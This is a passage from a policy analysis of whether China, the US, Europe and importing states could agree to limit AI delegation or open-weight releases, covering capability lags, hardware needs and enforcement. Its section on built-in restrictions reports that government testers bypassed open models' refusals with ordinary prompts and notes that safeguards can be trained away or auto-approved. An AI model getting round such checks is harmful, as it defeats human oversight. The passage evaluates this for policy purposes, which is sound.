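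"Human control" could mean that a person must approve each important decision, which would support a limit on delegation. It could also mean that people must be able to shut a system down when it misbehaves, in which case a company could let AI dismiss all its drivers and still comply. Reuters' *Xi pitches China as leader of a new global artificial intelligence order* reports that Xi warned of autonomous systems that evade human oversight, which suggests the second meaning.

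Xi's offers to poorer countries were more specific than his rules. He promised 5,000 training places over five years, AI cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union, and a weather warning system for 30 countries. Without naming the United States, he also criticised governments that apply the idea of national security too broadly to AI. Reuters quotes a commentary from an account affiliated with the state broadcaster that was blunter about the rivalry and described China's open-source ecosystem as part of "another order".

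Open weights suit this diplomacy. American export controls restrict China's supply of advanced chips, which probably makes it harder for Chinese companies to run models for customers worldwide. If they publish the weights, foreign users can supply the hardware to run them. China may therefore find it harder than the United States to replace open weights with a closed service, and it could lose more influence if releases were limited.

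### A new organisation in Shanghai

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai, gives China's AI diplomacy a permanent institution. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the founding agreement for China on 16 July 2026, and representatives of 29 countries became founding signatories at the ceremony, according to the foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). WAICO's stated purpose is to promote international cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a beneficial, safe and fair way.

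WAICO's functions include encouraging an open-source ecosystem, harmonising technical standards and making systems work together, according to the Russian government's announcement in Interfax's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ* (2026). The day after the signing, several Chinese government departments issued an action plan on AI cooperation. Its eight areas of work include wider sharing of open-source ecosystems, according to a summary from China's State Council (2026). The plan does not mention WAICO, but Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China’s Global South AI push* (2026) calls the plan "unmistakably the new body's to-do list".

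Anna Sytnik, a member of a Russian expert council on the BRICS countries, describes the agreement's terms in *Интеллектуальное большинство*. Any state may join, and each member has one vote in the governing council. The council decides by consensus if it can, and otherwise by a two-thirds majority. It deals only with civilian AI, and members settle disputes by consultation, with no compulsory arbitration. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, adds that the council needs a quorum of at least two-thirds of all members, which he thinks may cause problems early on.

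By 12 August Wang was counting 38 founding states, but Sytnik notes that none belonged to the G7 or the European Union. Seven of the eleven BRICS members had signed, but India had not. In November China became the first country to ratify the agreement, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026).

WAICO could be a forum for a use-only agreement. Its members could agree on a civilian rule, such as a ban on fully automated dismissals, without conflicting with any of the functions the Russian government listed. But the organisation would depend on each member's own authorities to enforce the rule, and military decisions would fall outside its scope.

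A release limit would be much harder to pass in WAICO. Many members would lose access to future models, like the importing states in the theoretical discussion. If all 38 founders ratified and voted, 13 of them could block a proposal. China could still negotiate a release limit directly with the United States, but it would have to explain to WAICO's members why it was withdrawing something it had promised to share. The organisation therefore makes openness harder for China to abandon than it was before July 2026.

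### What each kind of limit would damage

The two governments' reasons overlap a good deal. Both want more firms to use AI, less dependence on suppliers they do not control, and influence abroad. Their aims vary in how much they depend on delegating decisions to AI and on publishing weights.

| Aim | Damage from a use limit | Damage from a release limit |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial: more AI in business and government | Small for a rule on dismissals, large for a cap on all delegated work | Moderate, since closed services remain available |
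| Industrial: cheap models for startups and researchers | Small | Large |
| Sovereignty: control over data and suppliers | Small, unless inspectors need access to sensitive systems | Large for users who cannot obtain weights privately |
| Soft power: influence through widely used models | Small | Large, unless other exports can replace them |

Adoption is the only aim that a use limit could seriously damage, and a government can want adoption without caring about open weights. If every American developer closed its models, the White House would still want companies to use them and would probably still oppose a broad cap on delegation. So a state that rejects such a cap may not be doing so because of its open-weight strategy.

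This distinction corresponds to two quantities in the worked example. Adoption targets raise C, the output that a state loses by limiting delegation, while soft power and cheap models raise v. If leakage is 0.1, raising C from 6 to 8 reduces the value of a use-only agreement to the state from 3.4 to 1.6. It also lowers the level of leakage at which the agreement stops being worth signing from two-thirds to one-half. If C stays at 6 and v rises from 2 to 4, the use-only agreement is still worth 3.4, but the value of a use-and-release agreement falls from 2 to 0.

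Sovereignty is harder to classify because the benefit depends on who holds the weights. An American defence agency that wants to run a model on classified data needs a copy of the weights, but the weights need not be public. A release limit that allowed licensed transfers could let the agency keep its copy. A ministry in Laos would get a licensed copy only if a producer chose to offer one. China and the United States produce most of the leading open models, but much of the sovereignty that comes from publishing weights goes to foreign users, and the producing country's own gain is their goodwill.

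A use limit might improve a state's reputation abroad. Xi already presents human control as part of what China offers other countries, so a promise to reserve certain decisions for people would fit his message. The harm would come from verification, if foreign inspectors wanted to examine Chinese companies' software. China's texts give no sign that it would let them, and the Global AI Governance Action Plan repeatedly stresses respect for national sovereignty.

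### Did companies or the state choose openness?

This section has assumed that the two governments have an open-weight strategy, but the companies might have released their models anyway. Luong, writing in March 2026 for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, treats Chinese openness as part of Beijing's industrial strategy. Meinhardt and colleagues at Stanford concluded that government support was substantial but not the only cause. Lambert thinks Chinese companies chose openness first.

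The dates partly support Lambert. Alibaba published its first Qwen model in August 2023, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, several months before the State Council issued the AI Plus guidelines. But the five-year plan had endorsed open source in 2021, and Chinese executives pay attention to such signals even without instructions. The order of events therefore doesn't show whether the companies followed the government's preference or happened to share it.

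The companies also had commercial reasons for releasing open weights. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that keeping a model closed gives only temporary protection and that openness helps attract talented people. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so it can earn money when customers run a free model on its machines. A company that is behind its competitors can also give a model away to win users who would not pay for it. These motives would exist without state support, though subsidies for computing power or research would make it cheaper to act on them.

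The most useful evidence would come from cases in which a company and its government wanted different things. Luong's account would look much stronger if Alibaba tried to close its best models and officials pressed it to keep publishing them, and Lambert's would if Alibaba closed them and officials did nothing. Reuters reported in July 2026 that Beijing was weighing restrictions on overseas access to leading models, which is some sign that the state could end openness even if it did not start it.

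The Stanford position seems the most plausible on the evidence so far. Companies had good reasons to publish their models, the state liked the results, and officials then built domestic and foreign policy around them. Openness became a strategy, whatever its origin, once the government relied on it to keep promises to other countries.

In the United States, companies lead more clearly. In July 2026, 32 technology companies and industry organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, urged policymakers to support open weights and avoid premature restrictions, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). They conceded that open weights carry risks, but argued that defenders against cyberattacks need capable models as much as attackers do. Many of the signatories also sell to people who use open models. Nvidia's chips,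 for example, can run a Chinese model as well as an American one.

The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, although OpenAI had signed a letter against regulating open weights. Cheap Chinese models put pressure on both companies' prices. A release limit that applied only to foreign developers would benefit both companies, but China would have no reason to agree to it.

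How much an agreement would mean depends on whether companies or the state chose openness. If companies publish weights mainly because they are behind, they may stop when they catch up, with or without a treaty. A promise not to release the most capable models would then be shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense. If the state is driving openness, it can stop releases more easily by changing its policy, but it would also be giving up more of what it wants.

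### What the documents cannot show

A government's published reasons for promoting open weights do not show what it would accept in exchange for giving up the benefits. The White House lists benefits to startups, agencies, academics and foreign policy, but it does not rank them or compare them with the benefits of an international agreement to limit delegation to AI. Xi recommends both open source and human control in the same speech without choosing between them, although a negotiator would eventually have to choose.

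Whether China would agree to limit open weights would depend largely on the offer. Suppose the United States proposed to relax its controls on chip exports if China stopped publishing models above some level of capability. With more chips, Chinese companies could serve more foreign customers from their own data centres, which would replace part of what China gains from openness. Xi might accept, or he might refuse because he thought the United States could reimpose the controls at any time. His speech gives no evidence either way.

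A government's public support for openness can also be a bargaining position, like that of Putnam's negotiator who cites opposition at home. An American official could point to 32 companies and industry groups, and a Chinese official to WAICO's members. Both claims would be partly true, but the other side still would not know how much it would take to change the official's mind.

Vague wording makes the texts even less informative. The phrase "supportive environment" does not commit the White House to any particular model, and China decides for itself which technology is "non-sensitive". Either government could accept some release limits and claim that its policy had not changed. Spending is somewhat better evidence, because money spent on open models cannot be spent on anything else. But even NSF's $75 million grant shows only that the agency considered one project worth that much. An American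 president could honour the grant and still agree to keep much more capable models closed.

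## Official documents: Europe and the countries that build on other states' models

If China and the United States stopped publishing weights, each could still use closed models made at home, but most other governments that support open weights could not. These governments want AI that no foreign company or government can cut off, yet many get their models from American and Chinese developers.

### What the European Union exempts

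The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) identify such models mainly by training compute, the number of calculations used to train them. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

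A developer that publishes a model under a free and open-source licence does not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities or write documentation for companies that build on the model. If it is based outside the EU, it also does not have to appoint a representative there, so the Commission may have nobody in Europe to contact about a Chinese model that European firms download. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training material.

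The exemptions do not cover models with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft, whether or not they publish the weights. Protection against theft makes little sense for weights that anyone can download. These duties make publication more demanding but do not forbid it.

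The exemptions also do not apply if the licence allows only research use, bans redistribution, requires extra permission above a certain number of users, or requires a separate commercial licence for specific uses. A developer also loses the exemptions if it charges for access to the model, although it may sell optional support.

The European Commission allows open licences to restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the restrictions are proportionate and do not discriminate. A developer could arguably keep its exemptions while forbidding employers to automate dismissal decisions with its model, though it could not see whether they complied.

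Under the European rules, a company that adapts someone else's model takes on the developer's duties only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. A release agreement would need a similar rule to distinguish adapting an old model from releasing a new one. If it copied the European rule, developers could keep improving and republishing models from before the agreement, as long as each adaptation used less than a third of the original's compute.

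### European money and a French company

In June 2026 the European Commission published *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy*, which aims to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology. The Commission says that the EU relies on outside suppliers for over 80% of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property, and that other states can use such dependence as a weapon. Its remedies include open-source AI models and software for running AI agents, "taking into account the appropriate safeguards". It does not define the safeguards, which leaves it some room to accept a limit on releasing models later. Because the strategy supports AI agents, a broad cap on delegating decisions to AI would also conflict with it.

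EU funding for open models is modest. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Communication on European Tech Sovereignty* (2026) list €50 million for open models from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. They also list €25 million for ELLIOT and €29 million for DVPS, two projects on models that handle several types of data. Horizon Europe funds both projects, so these sums may overlap with the €50 million. A separate EU programme is paying €20 million of the €38 million cost of OpenEuroLLM, a project to build models that cover all 24 official EU languages. OpenEuroLLM is to publish its training data and methods as well as its weights, which is more than most open-weight developers publish.

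According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the Paris company Mistral AI raised €3 billion in September 2026 in a round led by South Korea's Samsung Electronics. That is about 80 times the total budget of OpenEuroLLM. The Commission's strategy names Mistral as a developer of sovereign alternatives to closed systems. On 29 October Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 4, which has about a trillion parameters. Mistral says that the model scores higher than any other Western open-weight model on one widely used index, but some Chinese open models score higher.

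Large 4 probably does not qualify for the EU's open-source exemptions. Mistral released Large 4's predecessor under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence (Mistral AI, *Mistral 3*), but anyone who wants to offer Large 4 to others as a service needs a separate commercial licence. That requirement looks like one of the Commission's examples of a disqualifying term. Large 4 may also exceed the compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token, or word fragment, of text. Large 4 uses about 52 billion parameters at a time, so it would cross the threshold if Mistral trained it on more than about 32 trillion tokens. The company's documents do not show how it classifies the model.

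The restrictive licence could help enforce a use limit because companies need Mistral's approval to sell access to Large 4. Mistral can therefore identify these companies and could require them to forbid automated dismissals. It has no such control over a firm that runs the model for itself.

The French state is Mistral's customer as well as its supporter. The armed forces ministry signed an agreement with Mistral in January 2026, and Mistral offered state authorities private access to Large 4 before its public release so they could test its cybersecurity abilities, according to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*. Pierre Stock, a Mistral vice-president, told the same outlet that nobody could cut off access to a model once people had copied its weights across the internet.

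That protection matters most to users outside France. A limit on releasing model weights publicly that still allowed private transfers would hurt Mistral's business and France's influence abroad, but the armed forces ministry would keep its models.

France also used its presidency of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, to promote openness. After three months of work with the Open Source Initiative, the group's digital ministers adopted a non-binding statement in Paris on 29 May (G7, 2026). The statement lists "strategic digital autonomy" among the benefits of open AI, but adds that governments should weigh openness against dual-use concerns and security vulnerabilities. It also distinguishes "Open Weights" from "Weights Available", the term for models whose licences restrict use, which appears to include Large 4. France thus got the United States, a major producer of models, and Japan,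 which adapts other countries' models, to agree to the same wording.

### Japan, Singapore and India

Japan's government supports domestic models through a national programme called Geniac. In March 2026 Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0, the country's largest model, with Geniac funding. People who inspected its configuration files found that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Abeja, which also received Geniac funding, built its model on Alibaba's Qwen. Singapore's flagship model, SEA-LION, which specialises in Southeast Asian languages, is also built on Qwen.

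Developers who build on a foreign model skip the most expensive stage of the work, which is training a base model on an enormous amount of text. They train the existing model further on a much smaller collection, such as Japanese documents. When the base model becomes outdated, they need either a new one or enough computing power to train their own.

A government can own a model in every practical sense and still depend on China for the next one. Homeland Security Newswire describes open weights as a source of leverage for China. That leverage applies only to future releases, because Beijing cannot disable the copy of DeepSeek V3 inside Rakuten's model.

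That dependence quickly became a practical concern in India when China proposed export controls in October 2026 that could require licences for some of its most advanced models. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes uncertainty for Indian businesses that use DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models, mainly about new releases, since the draft reportedly exempts weights that are already public. One Indian developer, Sarvam, had already joined the Nemotron Coalition in March. Its members, including Nvidia and Mistral, pool research, data and computing power to build open models. This reduces India's reliance on Chinese developers, but partly by increasing its reliance on an American chip company.

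### What importers would lose

An importing country would lose about as much from a use limit as a producer with a similar economy. The loss depends on which decisions people have to take back from machines, not on where the weights came from. Enforcement may be harder for an importer because its inspectors cannot question the model's developers, who live abroad. Release limits divide countries much more sharply than use limits do.

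| Position | Example | What a release limit would take away | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains and publishes its own models | France | Mistral's public releases and the foreign users they attract | Private copies for the state and for paying customers |
| Adapts imported models | Japan, Singapore | New base models for national programmes | Existing models, which would gradually fall behind |
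| Mainly runs imported models | Many businesses in India | New models to run on their own machines | Old copies and foreign online services |

In the theoretical example, v for an importer is the value of receiving open weights rather than releasing them, and leakage stays at 0.5. A producer that can replace open weights with its own closed service might put v at 2 and, as before, gain from adding a release limit. A country that would have to buy a foreign service might put v at 5, and the limit would lower its payoff from 1 to −1.

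Importers would still have some alternatives. Japan, a rich American ally, could pay for American closed models, but the supplier's government can interfere with those too. On 12 June, as Shivam notes, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, a closed-model developer, to restrict access to one of its newer models, Fable 5. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) interprets American policy as an attempt to make other countries dependent on complete packages of American technology. A government that shares this view would see a release limit as a way to force it to become a customer, even if the producers had sincerely adopted the limit for safety reasons.

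Licensed copies of the weights would give importers only limited security, because the supplier could refuse the next licence during a dispute. Importers would probably want the treaty itself to guarantee supply, and both producers would have to trust the importers to keep the weights from leaking.

### Why an importer might want to bind its suppliers

An importer also has reasons to welcome a limit on releases. Its labour inspectors have to deal with whatever Chinese or American companies publish, and a limit would give them less to deal with. The limit would restrict a foreign industry, so the importer's own developers would lose little unless they relied on imported weights. If a treaty also limited delegation in the United States and China, firms in smaller countries would face less pressure to delegate to keep up.

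A small country can seldom impose such limits alone. Open Future's *Beyond Open Source* (2026) argues that technological dependence has visibly limited even the EU's ability to enforce its own digital rules. A treaty could help because the supplier's government would have promised to police the supplier.

The EU depends heavily on foreign technology and already binds its suppliers to some extent. It requires developers who offer systemic-risk models in Europe, including American and Chinese developers who publish weights, to test those models and report incidents. This shows that an importer can want to bind its suppliers, but the EU's spending on open models suggests that it would not want them to stop publishing weights.

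The distinction probably holds for other importers. Testing before release places almost no burden on them and makes the models they download safer, while a ban on release would deprive them of the models. Japan's support for the G7 statement fits this pattern, since the ministers praised openness and listed its dangers without proposing to restrict it. Importers could even want a treaty that obliges producers to keep publishing. The more a government has spent on adapting Qwen, the more it would gain from such a treaty. The agreement most likely to attract importers is therefore one that limits how models are used but not whether they are released, and requires developers to test what they publish.

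### Who could continue without Washington and Beijing

Even if the two main producers reached an agreement, France would still have a company that can train a large model from scratch and has just published one. Developers in Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates and South Korea have also trained and published models. Releases could therefore continue in at least four other states, not counting the EU's joint projects or countries that republish adapted versions of old Chinese and American models.

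They would have trouble keeping pace. Chatham House puts about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance in the United States, and cites an estimate that the EU's planned AI gigafactories and France's own projects would provide perhaps 2% of global computing power in 2027. But, as in the theoretical example, their models would undermine a release limit if they were just good enough for the delegated job.

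If any one of those four could keep leakage at 0.5, six states would have to close together. With v at 2 and the states' choices treated as independent, each would need to think that each of the other five was at least about 92% likely to close. If only French models were good enough to matter, the lower threshold from the earlier three-state example would apply. France might also need the European Commission's agreement, because only the Commission enforces the AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models.

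Countries' choices about whether to publish model weights might not be independent, because the United States has some control over other countries' supply of chips. The French company Mistral AI, for example, trained Mistral Large 3 on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips. The United States could refuse to export newer chips to countries that kept publishing weights. This would slow the development of their next models, although they would keep the chips they already had.

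## Usage data and technical tests: how much open models could weaken a limit

In the worked example, both states knew how much delegation would leak to self-hosted models. No published study seems to have measured this under a limit on delegation, partly because few such limits exist. But researchers have measured several things that affect it, such as how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones and whether built-in restrictions still work after release.

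### Downloads, deployments and decisions

Most adoption figures come from Hugging Face, the largest site for publishing open-weight models. It tracks downloads and derivatives (models made by modifying another model). According to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen has more than 113,000 derivatives, compared with 27,000 for Llama, from the American company Meta, and 6,000 for DeepSeek. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) also puts Qwen first, with over 100,000.

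In spring 2026 CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, reported without giving a source or method that Chinese open-source language models had passed 10 billion downloads worldwide. That is more than the world's population, so it cannot be a count of users. CGTN also cited a Hugging Face report in which Chinese models accounted for 41% of language-model downloads on the site over the previous year. Unlike the 10 billion total, this figure refers to a known platform and period.

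Download counts measure file transfers, not how many decisions are delegated to a model. A company whose testing system downloads Qwen 200 times a day would add about 6,000 downloads a month without delegating any decisions. Another company would add only one download if it copied the model to its own servers and let it dismiss 500 drivers. Even when a model is deployed, a person may still approve everything it produces.

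Derivatives are slightly better evidence of use because someone made the effort to change the model. But a derivative may be a student's experiment or a copy compressed to run on a smaller computer.

In January 2026 Microsoft estimated that DeepSeek's use in Africa was two to four times as high as in other regions. Much of this is probably use of DeepSeek's free chatbot, which runs on the company's servers. An African firm that lets the chatbot choose which employees to dismiss is delegating a decision to AI, but it isn't running the model on its own servers, so DeepSeek could in principle close the firm's account.

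Firms can also use an open-weight model through another company's servers. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* says that any company with servers can offer these models to customers, and lists Amazon, Microsoft and the specialist hosts Together AI and Fireworks among those that do. These hosts know who their customers are, so even an exact count of open-weight model users would overstate the number who use them beyond an outsider's control.

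Licences do little to reveal the remaining use. Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a licence that requires some companies to sign a separate agreement before selling access to the model. But TechInformed reports that this condition does not apply to internal use. A delivery company that ran Kimi K3 on its own personnel records would therefore not have to tell Moonshot.

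### How far behind open models are

If open-weight models were much worse than closed ones, few firms would switch to them to escape a limit. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, using an index that combines scores on many standard tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, up from three in its earlier study, which covered 2023 to October 2025.

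Epoch's statistical test favors open models, because an open model counts as having caught up if it beats the closed model in just 5% of resampled scores. The lag grows to six months if the open model must simply have the higher score. The average gap was 8 points on the index, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch says even these figures may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers do not always release their best models.

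Government testers have mostly found longer lags. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, had about the same overall ability as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports a larger gap for another Chinese model.

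The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking skills. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI puts open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten through most of 2025, and warns readers not to draw conclusions about other abilities. In October 2026, Barry reported a lag of six to seven months on Epoch's own index of hacking skills in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

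In the latest general estimate, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka takes an open-weight model's score and finds the first publicly available closed model that matched it.

| Source | Open-weight model | Abilities tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May | Best available each day | General | 4 months on average, or 6 on the stricter test |
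| CAISI, April, as reported by Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |

Part of the spread comes from timing. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because the lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. The choice of tests also matters. In Raschka's comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. On a different index from the same company, Artificial Analysis, they scored 47 and 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The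 scales are not directly comparable, but the gap looks much wider on the second.

Raschka also found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, about three months further behind than Kimi. If China alone stopped publishing weights, the lag would grow towards six months as Kimi aged. American releases might then keep it from growing further, so a large Chinese concession might have only a modest effect.

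Tom's Hardware suggests that the lag could widen to nine months anyway, because the United States has tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies and developers of closed models are getting better at preventing distillation, which means training one model on another's output. This is a journalist's estimate, and DeepSeek is trying to move from American chips to Huawei's. But nine months is only one month more than the lag CAISI had already found for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

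### Short judgements and long tasks

Open models lag much further behind closed ones on some kinds of work than on others, which a single lag figure doesn't show. On a set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 91.4% and Anthropic's closed model Opus 4.8 at 90.9%, a difference within the margin of error. On CAISI's private test, in which a model must rewrite a whole program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, Opus 4.8 60.7% and GPT-5.5 78%. The programming task is longer, but that may not explain all of the wider gap, because developers also cannot prepare their models for a private test.

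AISI has a better test of sustained, unaided work. It built a simulated company network and asked models to carry out a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older on AISI's short hacking tasks, but on the long attack it only got as far as a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, and on the long attack it did worse than a seven-month-old closed model that had not been among the leaders.

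Kimi K3 did better when the two governments' institutes tested it together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

These results only partly apply to delegation in a business. AISI notes that it cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan, and only the second problem matters much to a firm that wants AI to run its purchasing department.

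Small differences in reliability add up over a long task. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and one mistake ruins the job, it completes a 50-step job about 61% of the time. At 98% per step, it succeeds only 36% of the time. A purchasing department would not accept a success rate of one in ten, though a criminal may. A firm with the less reliable model therefore has its own reasons to keep a person checking the work, which is roughly what a limit on delegation would require.

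Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that open models are already commercially useful. They say that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

Choosing which drivers to dismiss is more like answering the science questions than carrying out the network attack, and open-weight models are probably good enough for it already. A cap on all the work a firm hands to AI would mostly affect longer tasks, on which open-weight models still do worse. Open models would therefore weaken a dismissal rule more easily than a broad cap, at least for now.

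### The hardware a firm would need

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up 2.8 terabytes. Tom's Hardware lists 288 gigabytes of memory for Nvidia's Rubin accelerator, so a firm would need at least ten of these chips to hold the model, or five if it compressed each parameter to half a byte. Running the model for many users at once takes more chips. CAISI rented data-centre chips in the cloud to test the smaller GLM-5.2, and most firms that wanted a model of this class would presumably rent too.

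Smaller models need far less memory. Qwen 3.8-27B has about 27 billion parameters, so its weights take up 27 gigabytes at one byte per parameter and 13.5 at half a byte. A good desktop computer can run it, but its quality is lower. It scores 20 on the index where Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47 and the best closed model scores 65.

That cost is falling quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trail the best models by a year or less. If the pattern continues, by the end of 2027 a firm could run a model as good as today's best closed model on an office computer.

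Hardware needs affect leakage because they determine whether anyone outside the firm could notice it. The longest and most demanding tasks need the largest models, so firms that hand over whole departments to AI would probably still depend on a cloud company that a government could question. A firm that only wanted to rank its employees for dismissal could run a smaller model on its own hardware.

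### What a four-month lag means for a limit

Suppose several states agreed that a person must supervise any AI system at least as capable as the best closed model on the day of signing. At first, only a few closed developers would have such systems, and they could help enforce the rule by watching their customers. After a lag of four months, an open-weight model would reach the same level, and firms could run it without those developers' knowledge.

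Agreements also take time to come into force. California's SB 947 takes effect nine months after the governor signed it. On the same timetable, an agreement signed on 30 September 2026 would take effect on 1 July 2027. Open models would reach the threshold at the end of January 2027 if the lag were four months, at the end of March if it were six, and on 30 June if it were nine. In each case they would get there before the agreement took effect, so closed developers would never be able to enforce it alone.

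After that, opportunities for leakage at this fixed level of ability would keep growing. The first model to reach the threshold would remain available, later ones would be cheaper to use, and within a year or so one might run on a desktop computer.

States could instead require supervision only for models that match the best closed models of the past four months, so that the limit moves as models improve. Many open models would then be exempt, though Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been covered on release. Open models would weaken this limit less, but mainly because it forbids less. For example, a firm could lawfully let a five-month-old model decide all its dismissals without supervision. A moving limit makes sense if the danger comes from the newest abilities, but little sense if the danger is that people no longer make the decisions.

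A release limit can also be set relative to the frontier. If developers could release only open models no more capable than the closed models of a year earlier, the lag between open and closed models would roughly triple from Epoch's figure of four months. Work that needs the newest model would then stay longer on closed services, where developers can see it. The rule would not affect work that a year-old model already does well.

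A firm deciding whether to break a limit can lawfully use the best closed model and pay a person to make each decision, or unlawfully let a slightly older open model decide alone. Its choice therefore depends on more than the lag between open and closed models. Suppose a manager's review costs $100 per dismissal, and the penalty is $500, as in California. A firm that cared only about money would break the rule if it thought the chance of getting caught was below 20%. If the older model's extra mistakes cost the firm $60 per dismissal, the threshold would drop to 8%. The lag would barely affect the decision for tasks that old models do well, because the extra mistakes would cost almost nothing.

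Firms may also move to open models to save money long before any limit exists. At advertised prices, one of AISI's long test runs cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A firm that already ran its own copy of a cheap model could keep using it when a limit took effect.

### Whether built-in restrictions survive release

A developer could try to build the limit into the model by training it to refuse to make certain decisions without a person. But people who have the weights can quickly train such refusals away, and AISI's testers got past existing safeguards with little trouble even without retraining.

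In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most questions that openly stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused when given ten practical tasks that involved developing attacks on software and stated no bad intent. CAISI used only ordinary prompts, so it treats these results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. UK AISI and CAISI similarly found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such work.

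A delegated decision is even harder for a model to detect than a software attack. The request "Rank these employees by performance" could come from a manager who will spend a week reviewing the results, or from a program that will automatically dismiss the bottom ten. The model has no information about how its answer will be used, so even an intact safeguard would have to refuse both requests or accept both.

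### Filtering what a model learns

Filtering the training data is more robust, because disabling a safeguard cannot recover knowledge that the model never acquired. O'Brien, Casper and their colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with material relevant to biological weapons removed. They then compared what the models knew and tried to teach the filtered ones the missing material.

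The filtered models resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training on the kind of material that had been filtered out, more than ten times better than models with safeguards added after the main training. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. However, the models were small by current standards and could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

This weakness would make a limit on delegation ineffective. Someone trying to build a weapon may have trouble finding the missing science, but an employer already has the personnel files and would put them in the prompt anyway.

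A developer would have to remove the model's ability to complete tasks without help, which is what customers pay for. Moonshot describes Kimi K3 as an agentic model. Developers can weaken specific skills, as some Chinese firms have done with hacking before a release, and still have a product most customers want. But a model that stopped halfway through every task to wait for a manager would lose its users to one that didn't. The next user could also add the missing training, or write a short program that approves each step automatically. Filtering could make open release safer in biology, and so easier for other states to accept, without reducing leakage under a limit on delegation.

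### What it would take to measure leakage

California's law may offer the first good opportunity to measure leakage once it takes effect in July 2027. Researchers would need three figures that Hugging Face's counts don't provide: how many dismissals machines decided before the law took effect, how many they still decide afterwards, and how many of those are decided using self-hosted models.

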